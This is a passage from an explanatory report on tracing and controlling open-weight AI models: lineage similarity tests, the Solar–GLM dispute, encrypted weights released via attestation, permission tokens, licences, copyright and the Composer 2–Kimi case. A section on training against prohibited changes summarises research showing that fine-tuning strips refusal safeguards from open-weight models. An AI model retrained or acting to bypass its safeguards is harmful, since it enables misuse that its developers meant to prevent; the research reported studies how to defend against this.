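*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a model's lineage remains visible after another company has retrained and renamed it. The paper was partly a response to policies that treat the publisher's country as a model's origin. NVIDIA's Nemotron family suits the question because, according to its documentation, some of the models began as Alibaba's Qwen, some as Meta's Llama, and some as NVIDIA's own weights.

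The researchers used Cisco's kit to compare the weights of 184 models. VAIL, a smaller company, compared the behaviour of 1,159 models by running fixed inputs through each one and summarizing the resulting token scores as a list of numbers. The researchers then counted how many of each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in the catalogue were Qwen models.

| Documented starting weights | Qwen share of the 15 nearest (Cisco) | Qwen share of the 100 nearest (VAIL) |
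|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order, which would be very unlikely by chance, but the effect is modest. In Cisco's catalogue, a Nemotron model that started from Qwen has about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected by chance. The 20.9 per cent figure covers only the 22 models with documented Qwen weights. For all 37 Nemotron models in the catalogue, the share is 15.3 per cent, which is not clearly above the base rate.

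The count also can't be used to identify which individual models started from Qwen. In Cisco's results, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both among models that started from Qwen and among those that started from NVIDIA's own weights. Chang and colleagues took the parentage of every Nemotron model from its documentation. They warn that similarity does not prove descent, since shared data, teachers, tokenizers or training goals can also make models similar.

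### The accusation against Solar

A dispute in South Korea shows what can happen when someone ignores that warning. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, whom KoreaTechDesk identifies as the head of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch, and one team was due to be eliminated that month. As evidence, Ko cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which belong to the small rescaling layers.

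Upstage replied the next day with a livestreamed public session, where it showed training logs and intermediate versions of the model. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the compared weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model and that such layers look alike in most language models. He added that Solar shared only 41 per cent of its vocabulary with the other model, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70 per cent. Kim also argued that the remaining 99.9996 per cent must be completely different, but this doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared those weights.

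Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before further checks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

The technical mistake is easy to reproduce. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in value. Ko measured cosine similarity, which is 0.995 for the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1) because all their numbers are near 1. Subtracting the average from each list leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.1, 0.1), and the similarity falls to 0.

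Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made the same correction to the real weights. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell from about 0.95 to 0.01. After the correction, GLM and INTELLECT-3, which is known to derive from GLM, scored about 1.0, while Solar and an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02. Sionic AI concluded that these layers alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another. Its new analysis therefore removed the evidence against Solar but didn't prove that Upstage had trained the model from scratch, for which Upstage's training records are better evidence.

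A shuffling test would have exposed the problem. Reordering a list doesn't change its average, so nearly every shuffled copy of Solar's weights would have scored about as high as the original.

### Searching two million models

That accusation took three days to settle. A hub that searched automatically for undeclared copies of Larch could produce hundreds of false accusations in one run. If a test gives one false alarm in 10,000 comparisons, comparing Larch with the two million models on Hugging Face would produce about 200 false matches. Even if the test also found 50 hidden derivatives, missing none, four out of five matches would be wrong. Mapping the whole family tree would mean comparing about two trillion pairs of models, which would produce about 200 million false matches.

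With an exact p-value, the hub could require a match to have a p-value below one in a billion, and would then expect 0.002 false matches in the search for Larch. The related pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested against Llama 2 would easily have met this threshold. But their exact test needs the weights and a model of the same shape.

The false-alarm rate of a similarity score has to be measured, and the published tests are far too small for that. Cisco's four errors all seem to be missed relatives, which would mean no false alarms among 56 unrelated pairs. The true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, which would produce about 100,000 false matches in a search of two million models. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms. The high precision that Nikolić and colleagues report wouldn't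 carry over to such a search, because most of the models in their benchmarks were derivatives.

A similarity score is best used as a first filter. A hub could score every model it hosts, apply a stricter test to the few hundred matches, and ask those publishers for their training records before accusing anyone. Chang and colleagues also suggest that similarity should prompt further inquiry rather than settle the question by itself.

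### Merged and distilled models

A merged model has at least two parents, so the tester has to compare it with each candidate separately, and a positive result doesn't show how much each parent contributed. The evidence on merging is also thin. Kuditipudi and colleagues included averages of several fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues examined StripedHyena, whose makers took some layers from Mistral 7B. They tested it piece by piece and found that it probably shares the embedding layer and some attention weights with Mistral 7B. Neither case is an even average of Larch and an unrelated model, in which every weight is a blend of the two.

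A merge whose parents all belong to one family raises a different difficulty, because the test by Zhu and colleagues doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling. Suppose someone merges the customer-service Larch with a German Larch. The result will clearly match Larch-8B, but it will also match every other descendant of Larch, so the maker of the customer-service version can't use a match to show that the merged model contains its work.

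The researchers disagree about whether distillation makes a student model a descendant of its teacher. Cisco says it does. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if the student started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from the teacher's outputs. Their test flagged DistilGPT-2 as related to GPT-2, so it can detect a student that reuses some of its teacher's weights.

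Testers can judge other student models only by their behaviour, and the Nemotron study shows how ambiguous that evidence is. The models that started from NVIDIA's own weights had no excess of Qwen neighbours when Cisco compared weights, but they did when VAIL compared behaviour. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which might explain the difference, though Chang and colleagues say that the different catalogues or chance might also explain it. Cisco's definition would count such a model as a descendant of Qwen if it had been formally distilled from Qwen, but not if it had only been trained on text that Qwen generated, and comparing answers can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

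### What a match leaves out

Suppose a test establishes beyond doubt that a renamed model and Larch-8B are related. The result doesn't show which came first, so Larch's maker still needs a dated record, such as an entry in a signing log. The hospital's engineer now knows which registry entry to look up, but that entry has to exist. The lineage test can't recover the ban on covert surveillance or the advice against medical use, and someone would have to repeat the safety test on the renamed model. A tester can check part of the training record, as with Pythia, if the developer supplies the training data in the order it was used. If nobody outside the company has had access to the parent model, an outsider has nothing to compare the suspect model with.

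## The case for encrypted weights and approved hardware

A watermark or a lineage test can identify a copy of Larch-8B only after someone has made and used it. If that person was running covert surveillance, the harm is already done. The argument for encryption is that a condition binds only if the model won't run when someone breaks it. The company would encrypt Larch's weights before publishing them and give the key only to machines that meet its conditions.

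Model weights are easy to encrypt on disk, but ordinary encryption has to be removed before the model can run. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, the computation needs full access to the weights, so on a normal computer the owner could copy them from memory as soon as the model started. Some recent processors can prevent this by running the program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. The processor also hashes the software in that area to produce a measurement, then signs the measurement to produce an attestation. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection must also cover the GPU and the connection to it.

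### How the Weight Custody Manifest releases a key

OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open standard. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a valuable model on their own machines, as Pogorelec reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. If Larch's maker used it to supply the hospital, it would work like this:

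1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the encrypted files.
2. A manifest identifies the weights and sets out the release policy, which lists the measurements of approved software and the hardware evidence required. The company signs the manifest, and so does the custodian, the party that runs the key service.
3. The hospital starts the approved software in a protected area. The software asks the key service, called a broker, for a challenge, which is a value that works only once.
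4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor then signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
5. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and confirms that the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the approved list.
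6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts Larch's key with the temporary public key, so only that running copy of the software can read it.
7. The software has to renew its permission at set intervals. If a renewal fails, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

Suppose the approved software has the toy hash 518. If someone at the hospital adds a function that saves the decrypted weights to disk, the hash changes to 731 and the broker refuses to release the key. The hospital can't reuse an old attestation, because it contains an old challenge. It can't pass on another customer's attestation either, because the broker would encrypt the key so that only that customer's software could decrypt it. The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest applies, so the hospital can't substitute a laxer policy signed with its own keys.

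The last step lets the company withdraw approval if it later finds a flaw in the approved software. Each machine then loses access at its next renewal. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes the same idea as a renewable lease.

A measurement shows that the software is the version the company approved, but that version may be insecure. If it had a function for exporting weights, the broker would still release the key and the function would work. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar design, which also does not protect against flaws in the approved software or a corrupt administrator of the key service. All customers receive the same weights, so one leak would let anyone run Larch without a key.

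### What OPAQUE has shown

OPAQUE says it ran the whole exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public can check much less. OPAQUE published 91 test cases covering the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derivatives. All of them pass, but they use invented hardware certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. In the public demonstration, the program released a placeholder key when Siddique supplied the approved measurement and released no key when he supplied a different one. The demonstration involved no weights or protected hardware. These tests are good evidence that the rules work as written, but a developer would still have to test the hardware on the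 machines it plans to use. Researchers have also documented physical attacks on this kind of chip, and a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still inside the hardware or an attacker has extracted it.

The general approach is already in commercial use. Google lets customers run its Gemini 2.5 Flash model on their own premises in protected virtual machines. The customer has to buy a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and give Google its identification numbers, and a Google technician installs the software on site. If the machine loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes in a row, the model shuts down until contact resumes.

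### Permission for each question

Once the broker releases the key, the hospital can ask Larch as many questions as it likes. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a stricter format in which anyone can download the model but needs the owner's permission for every input. They call it OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal".

The user first computes a short value h(x) from the input x, for example a hash, and sends it to the owner. The owner combines it with a secret key k to make a permission token:

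p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then gives the model x and p. The output must be very close to the original model's if the token is right, and useless if the token is missing or was issued for a different question.

Cheng and colleagues reject the simplest design, a program that checks the token and then runs the model, because a holder could remove the check, as with any licence check in code beside the weights. The check has to be built into the model's own computation so that nobody can separate the two. They require that, even for an attacker who can see every parameter and has collected many valid tokens, it be infeasible either to build an equally good model that needs no tokens or to make a valid token for a new input.

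They discuss protected hardware, cryptography and obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it hard to analyse. Stronger protection generally reduces speed more, and they don't offer a finished design that meets both requirements at ordinary speed.

The version they propose for practical use, OML 1.0, detects misuse only after it happens. Each copy of the model contains its own secret prompts and answers, like the hedgehog prompts described earlier. A service that wants to host the model deposits collateral. Testers send the service secret prompts, and if it gives a secret answer without a record of permission, it can lose the deposit. With a deposit of $100,000 and a 60 per cent chance of detection, unlicensed use would cost the service $60,000 on average. That may be enough to secure payment, provided nobody can remove the secret answers. The deposit scheme would do little about covert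 surveillance, and Cheng and colleagues say that safety conditions need enforcement before the model answers.

### Passports and hardware locks

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) describes an older method that comes closer to building the lock into the model's arithmetic. The method adds "passport" layers to image classifiers. An ordinary network often multiplies a layer's output by a scale factor learned in training. A passport layer instead computes this factor from the layer's weights and a secret set of numbers, the passport.

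For Larch's four sample weights (0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08), suppose the passport is 1, 0, 2, 1. Multiplying each weight by the passport number in the same position and averaging the products gives a factor of about 0.22. With a false passport of −1, 2, −1, 0, the factor is about −0.08, so the layer's output has the wrong size and sign. Errors like this in several layers ruin the network's accuracy.

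Fan, Ng and Chan mainly wanted passports to settle ownership disputes, since a thief would struggle to invent a second one that worked. Passports are weak as a usage condition because the factors don't depend on the input. Anyone who has once received a valid passport can save the factors as ordinary numbers and never need the passport again.

Hardware locking ties the model to a kind of machine instead of a secret number. Clifford and co-authors, mentioned in the opening section, looked for low-overhead ways to do this without encryption. One method makes the model work badly after quantization, so it is inconvenient to use on hardware that needs low-precision numbers. Another ties the model's operation to physical features of a chip, such as how many cycles its arithmetic takes. The group aims to make unauthorised use inconvenient, and accepts that someone willing to adjust the model heavily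 could still use it. A lock against quantization would also stop Larch's legitimate laptop users.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for trusted chips, because a computer can work on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the owner multiplies every number by a secret key, 7. Larch's first two weights, in hundredths, are 12 and 7, which become 84 and 49. Someone who doesn't know the key can add these to get 133, and the owner can divide by 7 to recover the sum, 19. Real schemes hide the numbers far better and also allow multiplication.

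If the hospital ran a copy of Larch encrypted in this way, the answers would also be encrypted. In the simplest arrangement, the company would have to decrypt each answer for the hospital, which would let it refuse to decrypt them but also let it read them.

Speed is the main obstacle to computing with encrypted weights. Each multiplication reduces the number of further multiplications an encrypted number can undergo, and restoring that capacity is slow. The scheme commonly used for language models supports only additions, multiplications and shifts of position, so programmers must approximate functions such as softmax with these operations.

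Progress has been quick. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan (not the passport researcher), Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of a Llama model on one H100 in 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. The new method still took almost three seconds per prompt token and used 58.9 gigabytes of GPU memory for a model of only 8 billion parameters. In November, *TurboFHE* (2026), which spreads such work over several GPUs, still described it as computationally intensive and memory-demanding.

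These figures are also for an easier problem. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights readable, to protect the user from the server, so most of the work is multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones. Larch's maker would need to encrypt the weights. If the prompt were encrypted too, those steps would multiply two encrypted numbers, which takes extra processing. For now, anyone who wants to keep a large model's weights secret while a customer runs it at a useful speed has to rely on protected hardware.

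### Training against prohibited changes

Some researchers accept that everyone will have readable weights and try to make harmful retraining difficult. They train the model to keep refusing harmful requests even if someone fine-tunes it to comply. If this worked, the weights themselves would carry the condition "do not retrain this model for harm", and Larch could stay fully open.

Defences of this kind have performed poorly in recent tests. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such defences. For every model, at least one form of tampering raised harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. Casper and colleagues conclude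 that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently laborious.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may protect for longer than training the model to refuse. Larch's maker filtered out texts on making pathogens, and someone who fine-tunes the model to answer every question can't easily recover facts it never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole areas of science seems to give more durable protection, while filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity doesn't. One attempt at filtering for an OpenAI open-weight model was ineffective, so the result depends on how it is done. Filtering also works only for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It wouldn't prevent covert surveillance, which needs little more than the ability to summarise conversations, and any general assistant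 can do that.

### Whether a locked model is still open-weight

Casper and colleagues are right that a locked release isn't open-weight in the traditional sense. If Larch were encrypted, the hospital couldn't inspect its parameters, merge it with another model or shrink it for a laptop unless the company approved software for that purpose. Independent researchers would lose the access that has let them study other open models. If the company closed its key service, every copy would stop working at its next renewal.

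Supporters can reply that encrypted weights are an alternative to remote access over the internet, where the developer keeps the weights and sees the customer's data. In NVIDIA's comparison, remote access protects the developer's model, open weights protect the customer's data, and protected hardware on the customer's premises protects both. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use such hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. For a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, an encrypted model is more open than a remote one because the hospital can run it where the records are kept.

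The other reply is that encrypted weights could serve as a trial before open release. Nobody can recall published weights, so Casper and colleagues recommend that developers try partial access first and watch for unexpected uses. Larch's maker could give fifty hospitals an encrypted version for six months, then publish the readable weights if nothing went wrong. It would learn less from this than it might expect, because in NVIDIA's design the developer doesn't see the questions or answers and would depend on the hospitals' reports. Once the readable weights were public, encryption would no longer enforce the usage conditions.

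The case for locking is strong for confidential products and trial periods, but locking is a weak way to attach conditions to models that people are meant to download and change freely. Even a perfect lock wouldn't stop a customer from training another model on Larch's answers. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft still in progress, makes the related point that protecting a model takes more than protecting its weight files.

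### Conditions that a machine can check

A lock can enforce a condition only if the machine can check whether someone has met it. The conditions Larch's maker might want vary widely in how easily a machine can check them.

| Condition | What a machine can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | The software's measurement | Whether that software has a flaw |
| Stop after 31 December | The date at each renewal | A withdrawal of permission while offline |
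| Run only in one country | Which chip is asking, and how fast it responds | The chip's exact location |
| Credit the company | That the software adds a credit line | Whether the user deletes the line later |
| No covert surveillance | That an approved filter is running | Whether the people in a recording agreed to it |

Software is the easiest condition to enforce, because any change to it alters the measurement. Content filters can be enforced the same way if they are part of the approved software, since removing one changes the measurement and the broker then withholds the key.

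Suppose Larch's software renews its permission every 24 hours. If the company withdraws permission just after a renewal, the hospital can use the model for almost another day. A network failure of more than a day would also stop the model, even if the hospital has done nothing wrong. Shorter intervals make withdrawal faster and accidental shutdowns more common. Microsoft points out that disconnected machines can't rely on live revocation at all and need to enforce the rules locally. An expiry date can still work there, but only if the machine has a clock that the hospital can't turn back.

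Location is hard to verify because an attestation identifies the chip and its software but doesn't show where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that people often mistake attestation for evidence of a machine's custody and physical integrity, which needs a separate statement. Google's technician, who installs the model on a registered server, can confirm where the server is that day. Later, response times can help show how far away the chip could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a challenge within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server that sent it. That could rule out another continent but often not a neighbouring country.

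Encrypted weights and approved hardware mostly cannot enforce conditions on what a model is used for. The same software on the same chip can summarise interviews that people agreed to or calls that someone secretly recorded, and the transcripts may look identical. OML's tokens don't solve this, even though the owner approves each input. If h(x) is a hash, the owner learns nothing about what the input is for. If it reveals more of the input, the user loses privacy, and the owner still has to guess the user's intention.

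A developer can sometimes replace a restriction on purpose with one that a machine can check. Microsoft recommends a separate program that allows a model to take only listed actions. Larch's approved software could connect only to the hospital's appointment system, which would make it hard to use for monitoring phone calls. But the ban on medical decisions would still depend on the staff, since a doctor can base a decision on anything Larch writes, even an answer about appointments.

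## Licence conditions and the case against use restrictions

Supporters of licence conditions want the law to enforce restrictions that hardware can't. For example, a court can hear evidence on whether Larch-8B was summarising an agreed interview or a secretly recorded call, which no machine can determine. A licence binds people, so in principle someone who deletes the licence file still has to obey its terms.

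### Responsible-AI licences

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argues for licences that forbid harmful uses. Companies had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but compliance was voluntary and legislation was slow. A developer could put restrictions in a licence at once and base them on what it knew about the model's weaknesses. In one example, a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States forecasts poorly elsewhere, so the sample clause forbids using it outside that region.

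The paper also contains a model licence, adapted from Apache 2.0. Anyone who distributes any part of the model must include a complete copy of the licence. Users agree not to use the model or any derivative for any purpose the licence lists as prohibited, such as imitating someone's voice to damage their reputation, and not to let anyone under their control do so. After a breach, the developer may end the licence and demand the return or destruction of all copies.

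If Larch's maker used this licence, the person who fine-tuned Larch on customer-service chats would have to include the licence with the new version, as would the person who merged that version with another model. The ban on covert surveillance would also cover the merged model. But the fine-tuner is not responsible for strangers who download his version, because he doesn't control them. They learn of the ban only from the copy of the licence he passes on. If he leaves it out, he is in breach, but the next user may never learn of the ban. The audit by Xu, Ye and colleagues suggests that this happens often.

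McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023. The repositories included BLOOM, Llama 2 and the image model Stable Diffusion. The researchers want standard clauses because too many variants confuse users and dilute the licences' effect, but would still allow special restrictions in fields such as medicine.

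### What custom licences ask for

Many developers write their own terms instead. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes open-weight licences as increasingly customised. Some of the examples below come from the *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model, and from a later version of that licence quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. The others come from licences collected in Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

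| Term | Example | What an outsider must know to spot a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kimi K2: keep the copyright and permission notice in every copy | What is in the folder |
| Naming | Llama 3.1: begin a derivative's name with "Llama" | The model's parent |
| Size threshold | Kimi K2.5: display "Kimi K2.5" in any commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The model's parent, and the company's user numbers or revenue |
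| Acceptable use | Llama 2: don't process sensitive personal data without the consents the law requires | What the user does in private |
| Rival models | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: don't use the model or its outputs to build another foundation model | How someone trained the other model |

A size threshold spares most users, but it makes the duty depend on facts that no record in the weight file could contain. For example, a start-up that grows past the threshold may have to start crediting Moonshot AI prominently, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

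Terms also change between versions. Meta barred people from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, then lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 and added the naming rule. Moonshot AI changed its licence again for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Users therefore cannot tell which terms apply from a label that gives only the model family.

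### Whether copyright covers weights

Software licences usually get their force from copyright, which applies to everybody. Someone who copies protected software without meeting the licence's conditions infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. But if model weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them, so copyright can't be used to enforce a licence's conditions.

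Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that US copyright probably doesn't protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but Henderson and Lemley compare this to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the client the author. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably one, since they only determine how a computer turns inputs into outputs.

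Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. They are also sceptical that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because most developers don't own that data and collecting whatever is available online involves little creative selection. Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the model, but users can easily switch to another.

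This is a prediction about US law, made before any court had a test case. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar problems in Canada and the European Union.

### Whether a contract reaches the next holder

A developer without copyright can still rely on a contract. If the hospital clicks "I agree" before downloading Larch-8B from the company's page, it has probably entered into a contract with the company. US courts generally enforce such terms if users had reasonable notice of them.

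However, a contract binds only the people who made it. If someone re-uploads Larch without its licence and a surveillance firm downloads that copy, the firm hasn't agreed to the licence. The company might sue the uploader for breaking his agreement, but that wouldn't stop the firm from using the model.

US law adds another obstacle, called pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to copyright, and contract claims fall under state law. Appeal courts disagree about which contract claims are overridden. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that a contract differs from copyright because it requires agreement, so most contract claims would survive. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another rejected a website's attempt to use its terms of service to stop Google copying song lyrics. The site didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that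 it was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

The four records that accompany Larch include two licence terms, a duty to credit the company and a ban on covert surveillance, which pre-emption would probably affect differently. Henderson and Lemley consider naming rules vulnerable because they regulate copies and derivatives, and the duty to credit is much like a naming rule. The surveillance ban has a better chance of surviving because it protects privacy, which copyright doesn't. The duty to credit may therefore be harder to enforce in court, but breaches of it are easier to detect. Anyone who knows a product's parent model can see that the credit is missing, while covert surveillance is hidden by design.

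### Who would sue

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, despite clear misuse. People had used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences almost universally prohibit. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that used open models in this way. Meta sent takedown requests to sites with unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

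Developers have reasons not to sue over licence violations. Many train their models on text collected from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so winning a case over their own terms would help the websites that object to this collection. A loss would weaken every similar licence. Damages are also hard to calculate. If someone uses Larch to record people secretly, the harm falls on the people recorded, who have no contract with the user. Contractor and colleagues recognise that a lone developer can't easily enforce a licence against a large corporation. They suggest public lists of violations and volunteer lawyers who would pursue repeat offenders.

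Defenders of these licences can argue that a rule may work without lawsuits. Corporate lawyers check licences before approving software, and Contractor and colleagues expect companies to obey restrictions to avoid expensive litigation. Henderson and Lemley accept part of this, citing research in which people felt bound by contracts even where the law wouldn't enforce them. They also think narrow, specific terms could survive in court, especially against someone who clicked to accept them. And they think a licence could forbid some hateful speech that US legislators can't ban.

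They worry that such compliance comes mostly from people who were unlikely to do harm, and they would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. Llama 3.2's terms prohibit intentionally circumventing its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research, so they may deter a university laboratory more than a criminal. For Larch, the hospital's lawyers would probably take the surveillance ban seriously, and a stalker would probably ignore it.

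### Suing over the removal of a record

A developer might instead sue someone for removing the record. US law prohibits intentionally removing "copyright management information" if the person has reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. The term covers the owner's name, the conditions of use, and numbers or symbols that refer to such information. A watermark in Larch's parameters that holds a registry number seems to qualify. The law allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of a specific loss, which would make a lawsuit more worthwhile.

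Whether this law applies to weights is unsettled. It protects information about copyrighted works, and only against removal linked to infringement. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, erasing the watermark from the weights would not break it. Even if weights are protected by copyright, the developer must prove intent, and ordinary fine-tuning can damage a watermark the user didn't know about. US trial courts have also disagreed about whether the law covers copies that aren't identical to the original, and almost every derivative of Larch has different weights. The model card is more likely to be protected by copyright, but someone who discards it and keeps only the weights hasn't copied it.

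A neighbouring provision prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley see little use for it with open weights, which have no lock. The US Copyright Office also says that fine-tuning a model to get round its safeguards isn't circumvention under this provision. Encrypted weights do have a lock, but the provision would protect them only if they are copyrighted.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

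A dispute in March 2026 showed how a licence term can matter without a court case. Cursor, a US company that makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying it was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer. The traffic contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training.

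Moonshot AI's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then said that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that he publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. The shared tokenizer was convincing evidence together with the name, though it would have been weak by itself.

Cursor confirmed the link within hours, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's defence that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the model came from the base. In a friendly official statement, Moonshot AI said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

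It remains unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. The licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5", and cozypet argues that Moonshot AI wrote this clause for exactly this situation. VentureBeat also thought that Cursor might not have complied with it at first. But the arrangement with Fireworks may have included different terms. The dispute ended with public statements, so no court interpreted the clause.

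The ordinary MIT notice wouldn't have helped Moonshot AI much, because it has to accompany only copies of the software, and Composer 2's users receive answers from Cursor's service, not copies of the weights. Moonshot AI's extra clause covers services too, but the link to its model came to light only because Cursor left a revealing internal name where it could be intercepted. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. If the name had been different, Moonshot AI would have needed to rely on the tokenizer and the model's behaviour. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views, and the publicity served in place of a lawsuit. Publicity would have much less effect on an anonymous uploader with no reputation to lose.

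### The case for no use restrictions

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects all use restrictions. Its software definition bars licences from discriminating against any group of people or field of activity. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Larch's ban on covert surveillance fails this test, however reasonable it is.

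The case against use restrictions is partly practical. Developers build products from many components, and each restriction can conflict with another licence. Version 3 of the GPL, for example, forbids adding restrictions, so nobody can attach a surveillance ban to code under that licence. Vague restrictions are also hard to follow. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software for "Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can convince themselves that they comply.

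The case against use restrictions is also about who should decide how a model is used. Larch's maker advises against using the model for medical decisions but doesn't forbid it. If the licence banned this use, a team that fine-tuned Larch on medical data and tested it thoroughly still couldn't use the result in a clinic. Henderson and Lemley consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis arguably harmful, and they object to companies imposing such rules without public oversight.

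Supporters of restrictions can answer that in countries with weak laws on surveillance, the licence may be the only rule against a harmful use. This is their best argument, but it holds only if someone can detect the breach and enforce the licence abroad.

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence is permissive. It gives one broad permission for everything in a model release, including weights, code, documentation and data. Version 1.0 puts no conditions on the model's outputs and asks redistributors only to keep a copy of the licence and any notices of copyright or origin. Doubts about whether weights have copyright matter little for a licence like this, because if they have none, users were free to copy them anyway, and the developer loses only the power to require the notices.

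OpenMDW 1.1 appeared on 28 May 2026, and NVIDIA announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron. Earlier models in those families don't automatically move to the new licence. On 31 August, OpenMDW (2026) published a census of 48 groups of model releases from 12 groups of publishers. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48, so adoption elsewhere was still modest. The census left out community copies and quantized versions, so its total isn't comparable with the 40,000 repositories that McDuff and colleagues reported for responsible-AI licences.

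### What still needs binding under a permissive licence

Permissive licences still require notices, but most of the models that Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined lack them. A related problem arose in the OpenMDW census, where the hub's information for a model from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's licence file.

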